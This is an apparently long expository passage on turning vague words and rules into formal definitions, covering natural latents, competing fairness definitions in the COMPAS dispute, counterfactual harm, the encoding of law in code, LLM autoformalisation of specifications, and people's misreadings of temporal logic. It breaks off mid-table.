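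The small numbers of bits understate the effect of approximation, because bits measure average uncertainty, whereas "always" depends on the worst step. One disagreement about "near" while the robot is moving fast is enough to change the verdict. If two detectors disagree independently at one step in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of disagreeing at least once in a run of 1,000 steps.

Exact agreement on predictions is also hard to achieve, and two agents whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell showed this in 2024, in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, with an example in which mixing a tiny amount of another distribution into an agent's predictions changes its natural latents considerably. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial remedy, which is to look for latents that work across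 several kinds of thing, such as the redness of both cars and ink.

In 2025 Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood refuted a related theorem about resampling, which replaces a latent with a new one drawn using only one of the observations. That October, Lorell published a replacement, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which uses a different measure of error and shows that after resampling, the error in each of the mediation and redundancy conditions is at most five times the sum of the original errors. The mistake did not affect the translation theorem, but it undermined a proof that whenever a noisy natural latent exists, there is also a nearly as good one that the observations determine. Harwood describes his and Gillen's attempts to prove this in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, and Wentworth and Lorell announced a new proof about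 a year after their first.

It is less clear which everyday terms meet the conditions. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for using standard examples like gases, dogs, coins and trees, and rarely dealing with friendship or goodness. Its author plans to try the mathematics on harder cases, including monogamy and consciousness. One commenter doubts that even "chair" is natural, because chairs may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them.

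Another commenter proposes "honesty" and asks whether somebody who sets a poisoned ant trap is being dishonest. The trap deceives the ants, which carry the poison home as food, but most people would hesitate to call it a lie. A third suggests that calling something honest partly means approving of it. If so, two people could agree on every prediction about the trap and the ants and still disagree about whether setting the trap is dishonest.

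## Competing formal definitions of the same word: fairness and harm

People may disagree about whether an ant trap is dishonest because nobody has defined "honest" exactly. They can also disagree when the definitions are exact. If a contract requires a system to be fair, the developer and the evaluator may write different formulas for "fair", both of them clear, and the system may satisfy one but violate the other.

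### COMPAS

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that scores US criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its developer, Northpointe, calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica tested the tool on defendants in Broward County, Florida, which uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

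ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to later criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It grouped medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The final sample had 7,214 defendants, of whom 6,150 were black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
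| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| False-positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False-negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but were labeled higher-risk, out of all who did not reoffend. The false-negative rate is the share of people who reoffended but were labeled low-risk, out of all who reoffended. ProPublica concluded from these rates that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, since those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher-risk.

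Northpointe replied that the right test was positive predictive value, the share of people labeled higher-risk who reoffend. This share is similar for both groups. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant, the company whose products now include Northpointe's, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives exact definitions of both tests. Let S be the score, s the cut-off above which a defendant counts as higher risk, R the defendant's group (b or w), and Y the outcome, which is 1 if the defendant reoffends and 0 otherwise. Northpointe's test is predictive parity:

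P(Y = 1 | S > s, R = b) = P(Y = 1 | S > s, R = w)

ProPublica's test is error rate balance, which requires equal false-positive rates and equal false-negative rates:

P(S > s | Y = 0, R = b) = P(S > s | Y = 0, R = w)

P(S ≤ s | Y = 1, R = b) = P(S ≤ s | Y = 1, R = w)

ProPublica's and Northpointe's calculations are both correct, and both use the same 805 black defendants who got a higher-risk label and did not reoffend. ProPublica divided the 805 by the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's test in effect divides the 805 by the 2,174 black defendants with a higher-risk label, which gives 37%.

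Some of ProPublica's critics checked another definition of "fair", calibration, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, although the two definitions sound alike. Suppose that in both groups, half of the people with medium scores and 80% of those with high scores reoffend. If one group has 100 people with medium scores and 100 with high scores, 65% of those 200 people reoffend. If the other has 150 with medium scores and 50 with high scores, only 57.5% do.

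Statistical parity requires the tool to label the same share of each group higher risk. COMPAS fails this test, labeling 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants higher risk. Chouldechova considers statistical parity a reasonable standard in hiring or admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

The published rates call for some caution because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. The conflict between the definitions follows from arithmetic, though, so it doesn't depend on the exact figures.

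### Why the tests conflict

Chouldechova gives an equation that connects the two tests. For a group of N people, p is the base rate, meaning the share who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value.

The number of people who reoffend is pN, and the tool misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly labels (1 − FNR)pN people higher risk. These people make up a share PPV of everyone with that label. For each of them there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV people who have the label but do not reoffend. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate:

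FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.35 in two groups of 1,200 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.4 in the other.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 480 |
| Reoffend, higher-risk label | 390 | 312 |
| Do not reoffend, higher-risk label | 260 | 208 |
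| Do not reoffend | 600 | 720 |
| False-positive rate | 43% | 29% |

The developer can remove this gap only by creating another one. Raising the lower false-positive rate to 43% while keeping the PPV at 0.6 would require a false-negative rate of 2.5% in the group with the lower base rate, against 35% in the other. If the developer instead makes both error rates equal by raising only the lower false-positive rate, the PPV in the group with the lower base rate falls to 0.5. Only a PPV of 1 avoids this tradeoff, because the tool then never wrongly labels anyone higher risk and both false-positive rates are zero.

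In the Broward data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Some critics thought that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "higher risk" too low, but changing it would not have removed the conflict. Chouldechova shows that some imbalance in the error rates must remain at any cut-off where COMPAS satisfies predictive parity.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result, involving three conditions, for tools that give each person a probability in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

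- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who get a score of, say, 0.7, 70% reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They prove that a tool can meet all three only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates. One can see why by writing x for the average score of people who reoffend and z for the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so px + (1 − p)z = p, which rearranges to

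(1 − p)z = p(1 − x)

The balance conditions make x, the average score of people who reoffend, and z, the average score of people who don't, the same in both groups. If x is less than 1, then p/(1 − p) equals z/(1 − x) in both groups, so their base rates, p, are equal. If x is 1, then z is 0 as long as some people in the group do not reoffend. Everyone who reoffends then has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0, so the prediction is perfect.

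Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a tool can come close to satisfying all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem applies to a judge who estimates probabilities as well as to software, so replacing COMPAS with human judgement would not avoid the choice.

### Two definitions of harm

A definition of harm usually has to compare what happened with something that did not happen, and people can disagree about what that should be. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the common view that an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They make this precise by choosing a default action for comparison, such as giving a patient no treatment. If a is the actual action, y its outcome, and U a utility function that measures how well off the person is, then for a finite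 set of outcomes the harm is

h = Σ P(default would have led to y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y* of the default action. The maximum ensures that cases where the default would have been worse do not cancel out cases where it would have been better.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

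- her utility is below the default level, and
- the action, rather than some available alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Richens and colleagues give an example where the two definitions disagree. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80%, but the researchers say doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

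Their causal model assigns three traits to patients independently. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they survive without treatment, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are fatally allergic to Treatment 2. If 100 patients in exactly these proportions all get Treatment 1, the 20 who are resistant and not robust die. They would also have died without treatment, so Treatment 1 harms nobody when the default is no treatment.

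In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) count 16% of the patients as harmed, because their definition allows a comparison with any available alternative. Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of the 20 patients who die, and the other four are allergic to it.

If all 100 patients get Treatment 2 instead, the 20 with the allergy die. Ten of them are robust and would have lived without treatment, so Richens and colleagues count ten as harmed. Beckers and colleagues count all 20, although only 16 would have lived with Treatment 1 and the other four would have died whatever the doctor did.

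A treatment can harm somebody who would have died anyway. Beckers and colleagues take a similar case from the philosophical literature, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, but intuitively the heart attack still harmed him. Their definition of causation lets us hold some facts fixed when we imagine the alternative. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill Batman and remove the heart attack, he lives. Similarly, the disease did not kill the four allergic patients, because Treatment 2 did.

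We can separate the effects of these choices by keeping the definition in *Counterfactual harm* but making the other treatment the default.

| Definition and comparison | Harmed by Treatment 1 | Harmed by Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues, compared with no treatment | 0% | 10% |
| Richens and colleagues, compared with the other treatment | 16% | 16% |
| Beckers and colleagues | 16% | 20% |

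The choice of comparison therefore explains the whole disagreement about Treatment 1. For Treatment 2, it explains the rise from 10% to 16%, and the definition of causation explains the rest. Treatment 1 is less harmful under both definitions of harm, so a developer and an evaluator who only wanted to rank the treatments would agree. But if the objective were to harm no more than 5% of patients, Treatment 1 would meet it under only one of the definitions.

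The choice of default can also change what a system does. Richens and colleagues propose that systems maximise utility minus λ times harm, where λ is the weight on avoiding harm. If survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, and the default is to give no treatment, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so a system with any positive λ will choose Treatment 1. If the default for each treatment is the other treatment, both score 0.8 − 0.16λ and the objective favours neither.

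Richens and colleagues defend their comparison by arguing that people usually describe a medicine's harms relative to a placebo. This seems right for a drug trial. But if a doctor knew that a patient was resistant to Treatment 1 and not allergic to Treatment 2, and gave her Treatment 1 anyway, her family could reasonably object to comparing her outcome with that of no treatment. Richens and colleagues accept that the best available action may be the right comparison when a doctor can observe a patient's resistance and allergies.

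Even people who agree on one definition of harm have to agree on the default action it uses for comparison. Suppose a patient gets no treatment and dies. If a passing bystander failed to treat him, Richens and colleagues take no treatment as the default, so the bystander did not harm him. If a doctor failed to give him Treatment 1 when guidelines required it, they take Treatment 1 as the default. There is a 60% chance that Treatment 1 would have saved him, so the harm done by the doctor is 0.6.

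The default utility raises the same issue. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the default is that waiters get tips, as in the United States, but not where nobody expects one. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a default, because they think reasonable people can disagree.

The dispute about causation is harder to settle by choosing a default. Richens and colleagues object that holding facts fixed can blame the wrong person. In one example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The rival definition lets us hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not shoot, in which case a rescue would have succeeded. By that definition the officer harmed the soldier, even though no rescue attempt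 could have saved him. This is a strong counterexample, although Batman's heart attack shows why somebody might want to hold facts fixed.

### Whether the formulas helped

The formal definitions arguably helped by clarifying the dispute. They show that ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers, even though "COMPAS is biased" and "COMPAS is not biased" sound contradictory. More data would therefore not settle the disagreement, and the theorems show that better software would not satisfy both definitions unless it were close to perfect. People still have to decide which kind of equality matters, which is why Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

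The choice of fairness definition depends on values and also on what people do with the risk scores. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives defendants with a higher-risk label the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the maximum is two years and the minimum is one, the rates in Broward County imply that black defendants who do not reoffend serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who do not reoffend. Predictive parity does not prevent this. If courts instead used the scores to decide who gets help to avoid reoffending, the false-negative rate would matter more, and white defendants who go on to reoffend would miss out on that help more often than black defendants who do.

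Some disputes about harm also depend on facts. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more severely. Bob adds a third option, alerting him, and claims that he would then have swerved safely. The manufacturer assumes that drivers need 10 seconds to react, and the crash was 8 seconds away. The formal model doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that they disagree about whether Bob could have reacted in time, which somebody could investigate.

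Many readers of an evaluation see only the word "fair", not the definition behind it. A judge who reads that COMPAS is fair may assume that black and white defendants who will not reoffend are equally likely to get a low score. This is false in the COMPAS data, yet the evaluator's claim would be correct if "fair" meant predictive parity. Each side can also pick the definition that suits it. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who analysed the language of the COMPAS dispute, lists the choice of classification error among the strategies used in the dispute.

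Defining "fair" in an appendix only partly solves the problem, because people will quote the conclusion without the appendix. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the quantities themselves, which people can accept even if they disagree about what "fair" and "harm" mean. For COMPAS, the evaluator would report that 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a higher-risk label reoffended, and that 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants who did not reoffend had the label. For Treatment 1, the evaluator would report that nobody died who would have lived untreated, and that 16% of patients died but would have survived with Treatment 2.

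## Turning rules and intentions into formulas

A speed limit is less open to dispute than words like "fair" and "harm", since a car is either going faster than the posted number or it isn't. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested how consistently programmers would turn such a rule into code. They gave 52 programmers the same record of a car's speed over an hour-long commute, along with the speed limits on the route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to issue mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit, which could mean more than 500 tickets for the trip.

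Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) adds that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The researchers told one group to implement "the letter of the law". Other programmers worked from a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The rule leaves a lot of room for interpretation. For example, suppose the limit is 30 miles per hour and a sensor records these speeds, one per second: 29, 31, 32, 31, 29, 31, 38, 37, 33, 29.

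| When the program issues a ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| For every reading above the limit | 7 |
| For every unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| For every unbroken stretch more than 5 mph above it | 1 |
| For every unbroken stretch more than 10 mph above it | 0 |

All four programs use the same data and limit, but they differ because the law forbids speeding without stating how to count it. A police officer with a speed gun takes a single reading, so nobody needed to decide whether seven readings in ten seconds make seven offences. Officers also usually ignore the first 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit, though the statute doesn't mention this. An evaluator who reports how often a warehouse robot moved fast near somebody has the same problem. At ten readings per second, a three-second lapse could count as one violation or 30.

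The researchers attributed much of the variation to whether programmers followed the letter of the law or its intent, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). They later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who said yes if she could add an exception for herself. They had some reason to worry, since hills had pushed the test car over the limit even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. Programmers who had to follow the letter of the law could hardly have avoided treating this as a violation, but it shows that a program can follow a rule exactly without doing what its author wants.

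### Three coders and the Copyright Act

Lawyers might agree more than the West Point students, who had no legal training. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants translate parts of Australia's Copyright Act into Turnip, a language of if–then rules with obligations and exceptions. Turnip's basic true-or-false terms, called atoms, serve as predicates.

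In the first week, the coders worked separately on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as copying for research or study. Before the second week's coding, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of atoms. They then worked separately on three different provisions. The researchers compared each pair of coders by dividing the number of atoms they shared by the average of their two totals. If one coder used 60 atoms, another used 40 and they shared 25, their similarity would be 50%. The researchers did the same for rules, then repeated the comparison after tidying the code, for example by removing words like "the" from names and putting verbs in the present tense.

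| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as the coders wrote them | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Rules, as the coders wrote them | 0% | 1.01% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The rise from 4.27% to 57.64% is large but not very surprising, because the coders had just written a shared list of atoms. The two weeks are also hard to compare. Witt and colleagues changed the provisions so that the coders would not become too familiar with the text, but the new ones may have been easier to express in the same terms. With only three coders, the percentages may not generalise.

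These percentages measure similarity of text, not meaning. In Turnip, one coder can write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another can write it as two, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The comparison counts these equivalent versions as different, so the low figures for rules exaggerate the disagreement.

However, some of the differences affected the meaning. One provision gives the owner of copyright in a literary work, "other than a computer program", an exclusive right over certain commercial rentals. One coder wrote a single rule with "not a computer program" among its conditions. Another wrote a general rule that grants the right and a stronger rule that withdraws it for computer programs. Witt and colleagues consider both technically sound but find the single rule more straightforward. In this logic, though, a rule applies only once somebody has established all its conditions.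 If nobody has recorded whether a work is a computer program, the general rule still grants the right, but the single rule does not. Two officials using different versions could therefore reach different conclusions from the same incomplete file.

Another provision lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether copying for research or study is fair. Two coders translated "shall" as an obligation, and the third left the obligation out. In the rules printed in the article, only one coder includes the amount copied. The coders also divided the text differently. One used a single atom for "research or study", while another used eight finer ones. Witt and colleagues think the finer version follows the law better, because an Australian court has considered research and study separately.

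Most of these differences concern what the law means rather than what to call things, so the agreed list of atoms could not have prevented them. Witt and colleagues recommend that coders also read each provision in light of the context and purpose of the whole Act, and test the rules against decided cases. Even then, some questions cannot be settled in advance. Whether a news report gave "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work depends on the facts, and Australian courts rule only on actual disputes. The coders marked many such terms with an asterisk to show that a person must interpret them. This seems better than inventing a precise condition that no court has approved.

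Mistakes in this kind of translation can do a lot of damage. Witt and colleagues mention Australia's "robodebt" system, whose designers inadvertently encoded legal errors. The government raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous welfare debts, and the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

### Sound and complete translations

Language models can now produce formulas much faster than lawyers or programmers can. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal specification, and Dai and colleagues judge its results by soundness and completeness. If ⟦ψ⟧ is the denotation of the formula ψ, and ⟦η⟧ is the set of behaviours that the user means by the instruction η, then

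- ψ is sound when ⟦ψ⟧ ⊆ ⟦η⟧, so it accepts only intended behaviour
- ψ is complete when ⟦η⟧ ⊆ ⟦ψ⟧, so it accepts all intended behaviour

A correct translation has to be both sound and complete. Either standard is easy to meet alone, since a formula can be complete by accepting everything or sound by accepting nothing.

Their main example is task 135 from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Given a list of numbers, a program must return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. Positions start at 0. The right answer for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] is 1, because the 0 at position 1 is smaller than 6 and the numbers rise after that. For [1, 2, 3], it is −1.

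In the table, r is the program's answer. "Last drop" means that the number at position r is smaller than the one before it and that no later number drops.

| | Formula | Accepts for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] | Accepts for [1, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | r = −1, or r is the last drop | 1 and −1 | −1 |
| Strict | r is the last drop | 1 | nothing |
| Correct | r = −1 and there is no drop, or r is the last drop | 1 | −1 |

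The lenient formula is complete, but it is unsound because it accepts −1 even when the list contains a drop. The strict formula is sound but rejects the right answer for a list that only rises, which makes it incomplete.

An evaluator who tries a formula only on correct answers will never discover that it is unsound. This problem seems common. Dai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Cedric Richter and Heike Wehrheim, who had GPT-5 write specifications for HumanEval programs. Of the specifications that raised no false alarms on the correct program, only 39.5% rejected every faulty version the researchers tried.

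### When a proof succeeds for the wrong reason

Suppose a program for the same task searches backwards through the list but stops one step too early and never checks position 1. For [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], it wrongly returns −1. Its answers still satisfy the lenient formula, because each is either −1 or the last drop. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that the faulty program meets its specification. The proof compares the program only with the formula, not with the user's original instruction.

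Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, studied this problem on 1,403 human-written C programs, 903 of them incorrect, for 500 programming-contest problems. The researchers gave language models the written requirement and the program, without saying whether the program was correct, and asked for a specification that a verifier could check.

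Verification against a faithful specification should succeed for a correct program and fail for an incorrect one. Wang and colleagues distinguish two explanations for an incorrect program passing. The specification may be weak, like the lenient formula, and accept wrong answers along with right ones. Or the program may have misled the model into specifying the program's actual behaviour. In the example above, a misled specification would ask for the last drop at position 2 or later, or −1 if there is none. That formula describes what the faulty program does and rejects the right answer, 1. The researchers told weak specifications from misled ones by running up to 40 test cases for each, so their classification is approximate.

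They found that both kinds of specification let incorrect programs pass verification. For correct programs, adding the written requirement did not raise the share of specifications that passed, so a high pass rate on correct programs is poor evidence that a model has used the requirement.

This is a problem for tools that revise a specification until the proof succeeds, because if the program is wrong, the tool can stop only once the specification is wrong too. Wang and colleagues instead had the model work out the expected behaviour from the requirement alone, then use the code to fill in details that the verifier needs. The model could stop with a failed proof if a second model judged the specification faithful. This did not fully solve the problem, and the formal specifications were also worse at predicting whether a program met its requirement than HoarePrompt, a method in which a language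 model describes the program's states in ordinary language. A formal proof is much more rigorous than such a description, but it is of little use if the model has translated the requirement badly.

### Voting and translating back

Only the user knows the intended behaviour, so a program cannot directly check whether a translation is correct. As a substitute, developers have tried having the program check whether several translations agree.

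The simplest way to choose a translation is by vote. A language model translates the instruction many times, a solver (a program that reasons about formulas) groups the results by meaning, and the largest group wins. Dai and colleagues did this for task 135 with the model Qwen3.6-Flash. Of the 30 translations, eight gave the lenient formula and five gave the correct one. No group among the other 17 was larger, so the lenient formula won even though it was wrong.

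More votes would not have helped. If 8 in 30 and 5 in 30 are the model's true rates, then with 300 translations the lenient formula would get more votes than the correct one over 99% of the time. Voting removes random slips, but if a mistake is the model's most likely answer, adding votes makes that mistake more likely to win.

In round-trip translation, the model turns a formula into English and then back into a formula, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. This catches translations that change the meaning. But the lenient formula would pass, because it translates accurately into "return −1, or return the last position at which the numbers drop" and back again, and nothing in the round trip compares it with the original instruction. A person who compared the English version with the instruction might notice the missing condition.

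### Contrapuntal languages

Dai and colleagues propose translating the instruction into two formal languages so different in structure that the model is less likely to make the same mistake in both. They call these contrapuntal languages, after the musical technique of combining independent melodies.

The method starts by prompting the model for ten ordinary translations, some or all of which may be wrong. These serve as seeds. A solver then cuts the seeds into fragments in two different ways, and each set of fragments becomes the building blocks of a new language.

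For example, suppose one seed is "near implies slow". The first language could have these two blocks:

- "near implies ▢"
- "slow"

The second language could have three:

- "▢ implies ▢"
- "near"
- "slow"

The boxes are gaps for other blocks. Both languages can express the seed, but the first needs two blocks and the second needs three, so the model has to assemble the formula differently. The solver ensures that both languages can express every seed and that no seed can have the same structure in both. A single extra block can break the second condition. If the second language also had "▢ implies slow", the model could write the seed there with two blocks, "▢ implies slow" and "near". The seed would then have the same structure in both languages, so the pair would no longer qualify.

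The model next translates the original instruction ten times in each language. The blocks abbreviate pieces of ordinary logic, so a solver can compare formulas from the two languages. The method accepts a formula only if the solver can prove it equivalent to one from the other language. In task 135, both languages contained blocks, taken from the correct seeds, that stop a formula from always accepting −1. The model used these blocks in both languages, and the method accepted the correct formula.

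Dai and colleagues tested the method on 161 HumanEval tasks and 175 harder competition problems from LiveCodeBench. They counted a formula as correct if it accepted all the right answers in their tests and detected every faulty program. The table averages their results over three model settings, which were GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.6-Flash with reasoning mode, and Qwen3.6-Flash without it.

| | Accepted formulas that were correct, HumanEval | Same, LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted formula, HumanEval | Same, LiveCodeBench |
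|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-trip translation | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |
| Voting | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Contrapuntal languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |

All three methods do better than accepting every valid translation without a check, which gives 32% correct on HumanEval and 19% on LiveCodeBench. Contrapuntal languages do best on average. Dai and colleagues report a relative improvement over the strongest alternative of 12.0% on HumanEval and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. Round-trip translation was slightly better in one setting, Qwen with reasoning on HumanEval.

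Even with the best method, about 40% of the accepted formulas failed the correctness test. Some of these may be correct, because the strict version of the test fails a formula if the solver times out on a right answer. If the solver has to confirm only 80% of the right answers and reject none, the method's score on HumanEval rises from 60% to 67%. But the tests cover only some inputs, so a formula that passes may still be wrong on others.

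The method also leaves most tasks without a formula. This is partly a good thing, because a developer who gets no formula at least knows that the work remains to be done. On LiveCodeBench, only 13% of tasks had a correct formula among the seeds, which Dai and colleagues treat as the upper limit for any method. Voting accepted a formula for 49% of tasks, so it must have accepted wrong ones for more than a third of all tasks. The method requires the model to process about 1.4 times as much text as voting does, and 2.5 times as much as round-trip translation.

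### How translators come to share an error

Agreement between two translators is good evidence only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Dai and colleagues measured how often pairs of wrong formulas had the same meaning. On HumanEval tasks, 25.2% of pairs did when the model wrote both formulas in the ordinary language, and 21.9% did when it wrote one in each contrapuntal language. On LiveCodeBench, the figure fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. The contrapuntal languages therefore make shared errors rarer, though the change on HumanEval is modest.

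One reason is that both languages come from the same seeds. Most of the wrong formulas the method accepted were for tasks where no seed was correct. Dai and colleagues tried giving each language its own seeds by splitting the seeds at random and dropping the requirement of different structures. The share of correct formulas among those accepted fell by 15% in relative terms. In task 135, one of the two languages then produced no correct formulas for the other to match, while the lenient formula still appeared in both.

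Human translators can share errors in the same way. The three copyright coders agreed on a list of atoms before they started, which made their work much more similar. But if that list had contained a misreading of the Act, all three would probably have repeated it, and their agreement would have made the misreading look correct.

The instruction itself can also lead everyone to make the same error. Almost anyone who translates the warehouse rule "go slowly until nobody is near" will write U, which a docked robot with a permanent neighbour can never satisfy. A hundred people and a hundred language models could all agree on that formula because the sentence they all read does not mention that case.

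Disagreement can be more informative. HumanEval's task 154 asks whether a second word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside a first word, but leaves the case of an empty second word undefined. Of 22 valid direct translations, 13 formed the largest group, which required the answer "true" for an empty second word, and only two required "false". A vote would have selected "true" and hidden the ambiguity. With contrapuntal languages, eight of ten translations in one language required "false", and all ten in the other required "true".

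A translation into only one of the languages would have made the answer seem certain, and the benchmark's own solution returns "true". But the instruction can be read either way, so more translations cannot determine which reading the user wants, and somebody has to ask the user about the empty word.

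## How well people read formal specifications

Somebody has to read a formula to check that it matches what the user wants, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Papers on temporal logic often claim that people can do this easily. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. Three cited relevant research from the social sciences. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than the authors could interpret the specifications.

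Readers can misread a formula, or they can understand it but fail to foresee what it allows. For example, F(dock) requires a warehouse robot to be at its dock at some step, so a reader who thinks the robot must stay there has misread it. Another reader may know what F(dock) means but approve it without noticing that the robot could wander for a year before docking. She would correctly say that such a run satisfies the formula if you showed it to her, but she didn't think of it. Misreading can make a developer and an evaluator disagree about particular runs, while failing to foresee consequences can leave them in complete agreement about a formula that neither should have approved.

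### Mistakes about operators

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began studying linear temporal logic (LTL) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) reports their surveys of students in three successive years of a logic course and of 29 researchers with some LTL experience. Participants described formulas in English, wrote formulas from English sentences, and judged whether a formula accepted a given trace. These tasks test whether people read and write formulas correctly, but not whether they foresee a formula's consequences.

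The researchers got 15% of their descriptions wrong, and the students got 23% to 24% wrong. Both groups did worse at writing formulas, with the researchers getting 28% wrong and the students 47%.

Greenman and colleagues later collected more than 3,000 answers in five surveys that covered both LTL and LTLf. One survey went to people at a specialist symposium on finite-trace logic in AI, who are the kind of people one might ask to check a specification. The 24 who responded got about 20% of their descriptions and 34% of their formulas wrong. Some were in a hurry because the organisers had set aside 15 minutes, and only 11 called themselves knowledgeable about LTLf. The questions also asked for an answer in each logic, so one misunderstanding could count twice.

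Both studies sorted the wrong answers into a catalogue. These are its main entries.

| Label | Mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak U | Thinking that "x U y" doesn't require y to happen | Accepting a run where x stays true forever and y never comes |
| Exclusive U | Thinking that x must stop when y starts | Rejecting a run where both are true at that step |
| Implicit G | Leaving out "always", or adding it | Writing "near implies slow", which covers only the first step |
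| Implicit F | Leaving out "eventually", or adding it | Writing "dock", which requires the robot to start at its dock |
| Bad State Index | Applying a condition at the wrong step | Writing "x and y" to mean "x and then y" |
| Spreading X | Thinking that "next" also covers the steps before it | Reading X(X(red)) as three red steps in a row |
| Implicit Prefix | Restricting how a run ends but not what comes before | See the light example below |
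| Cycle G | Thinking that "always" can skip steps | Writing G(blue and X(not blue)) for a light that alternates, which no run satisfies |
| Trace-Split U | Treating the two sides of "until" as separate parts of the run | Writing G(green) U G(not green) for a light that goes off for good |
| Length (LTLf only) | Requiring too many or too few steps | Thinking that "not X(blue)" requires a second step |
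| Last | Trying to describe the final step in LTL | Writing F(G(green)) for "green is on at the end" |

When they described formulas, half the students in one class made the Weak U mistake, and so did nine of the 11 students who explained their thinking aloud. Two of the 29 researchers also made it.

Exclusive U could affect the warehouse robot. Suppose a person stands near the robot and then leaves, but the robot keeps moving slowly.

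| Step | near | slow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes |
| 1 | yes | yes |
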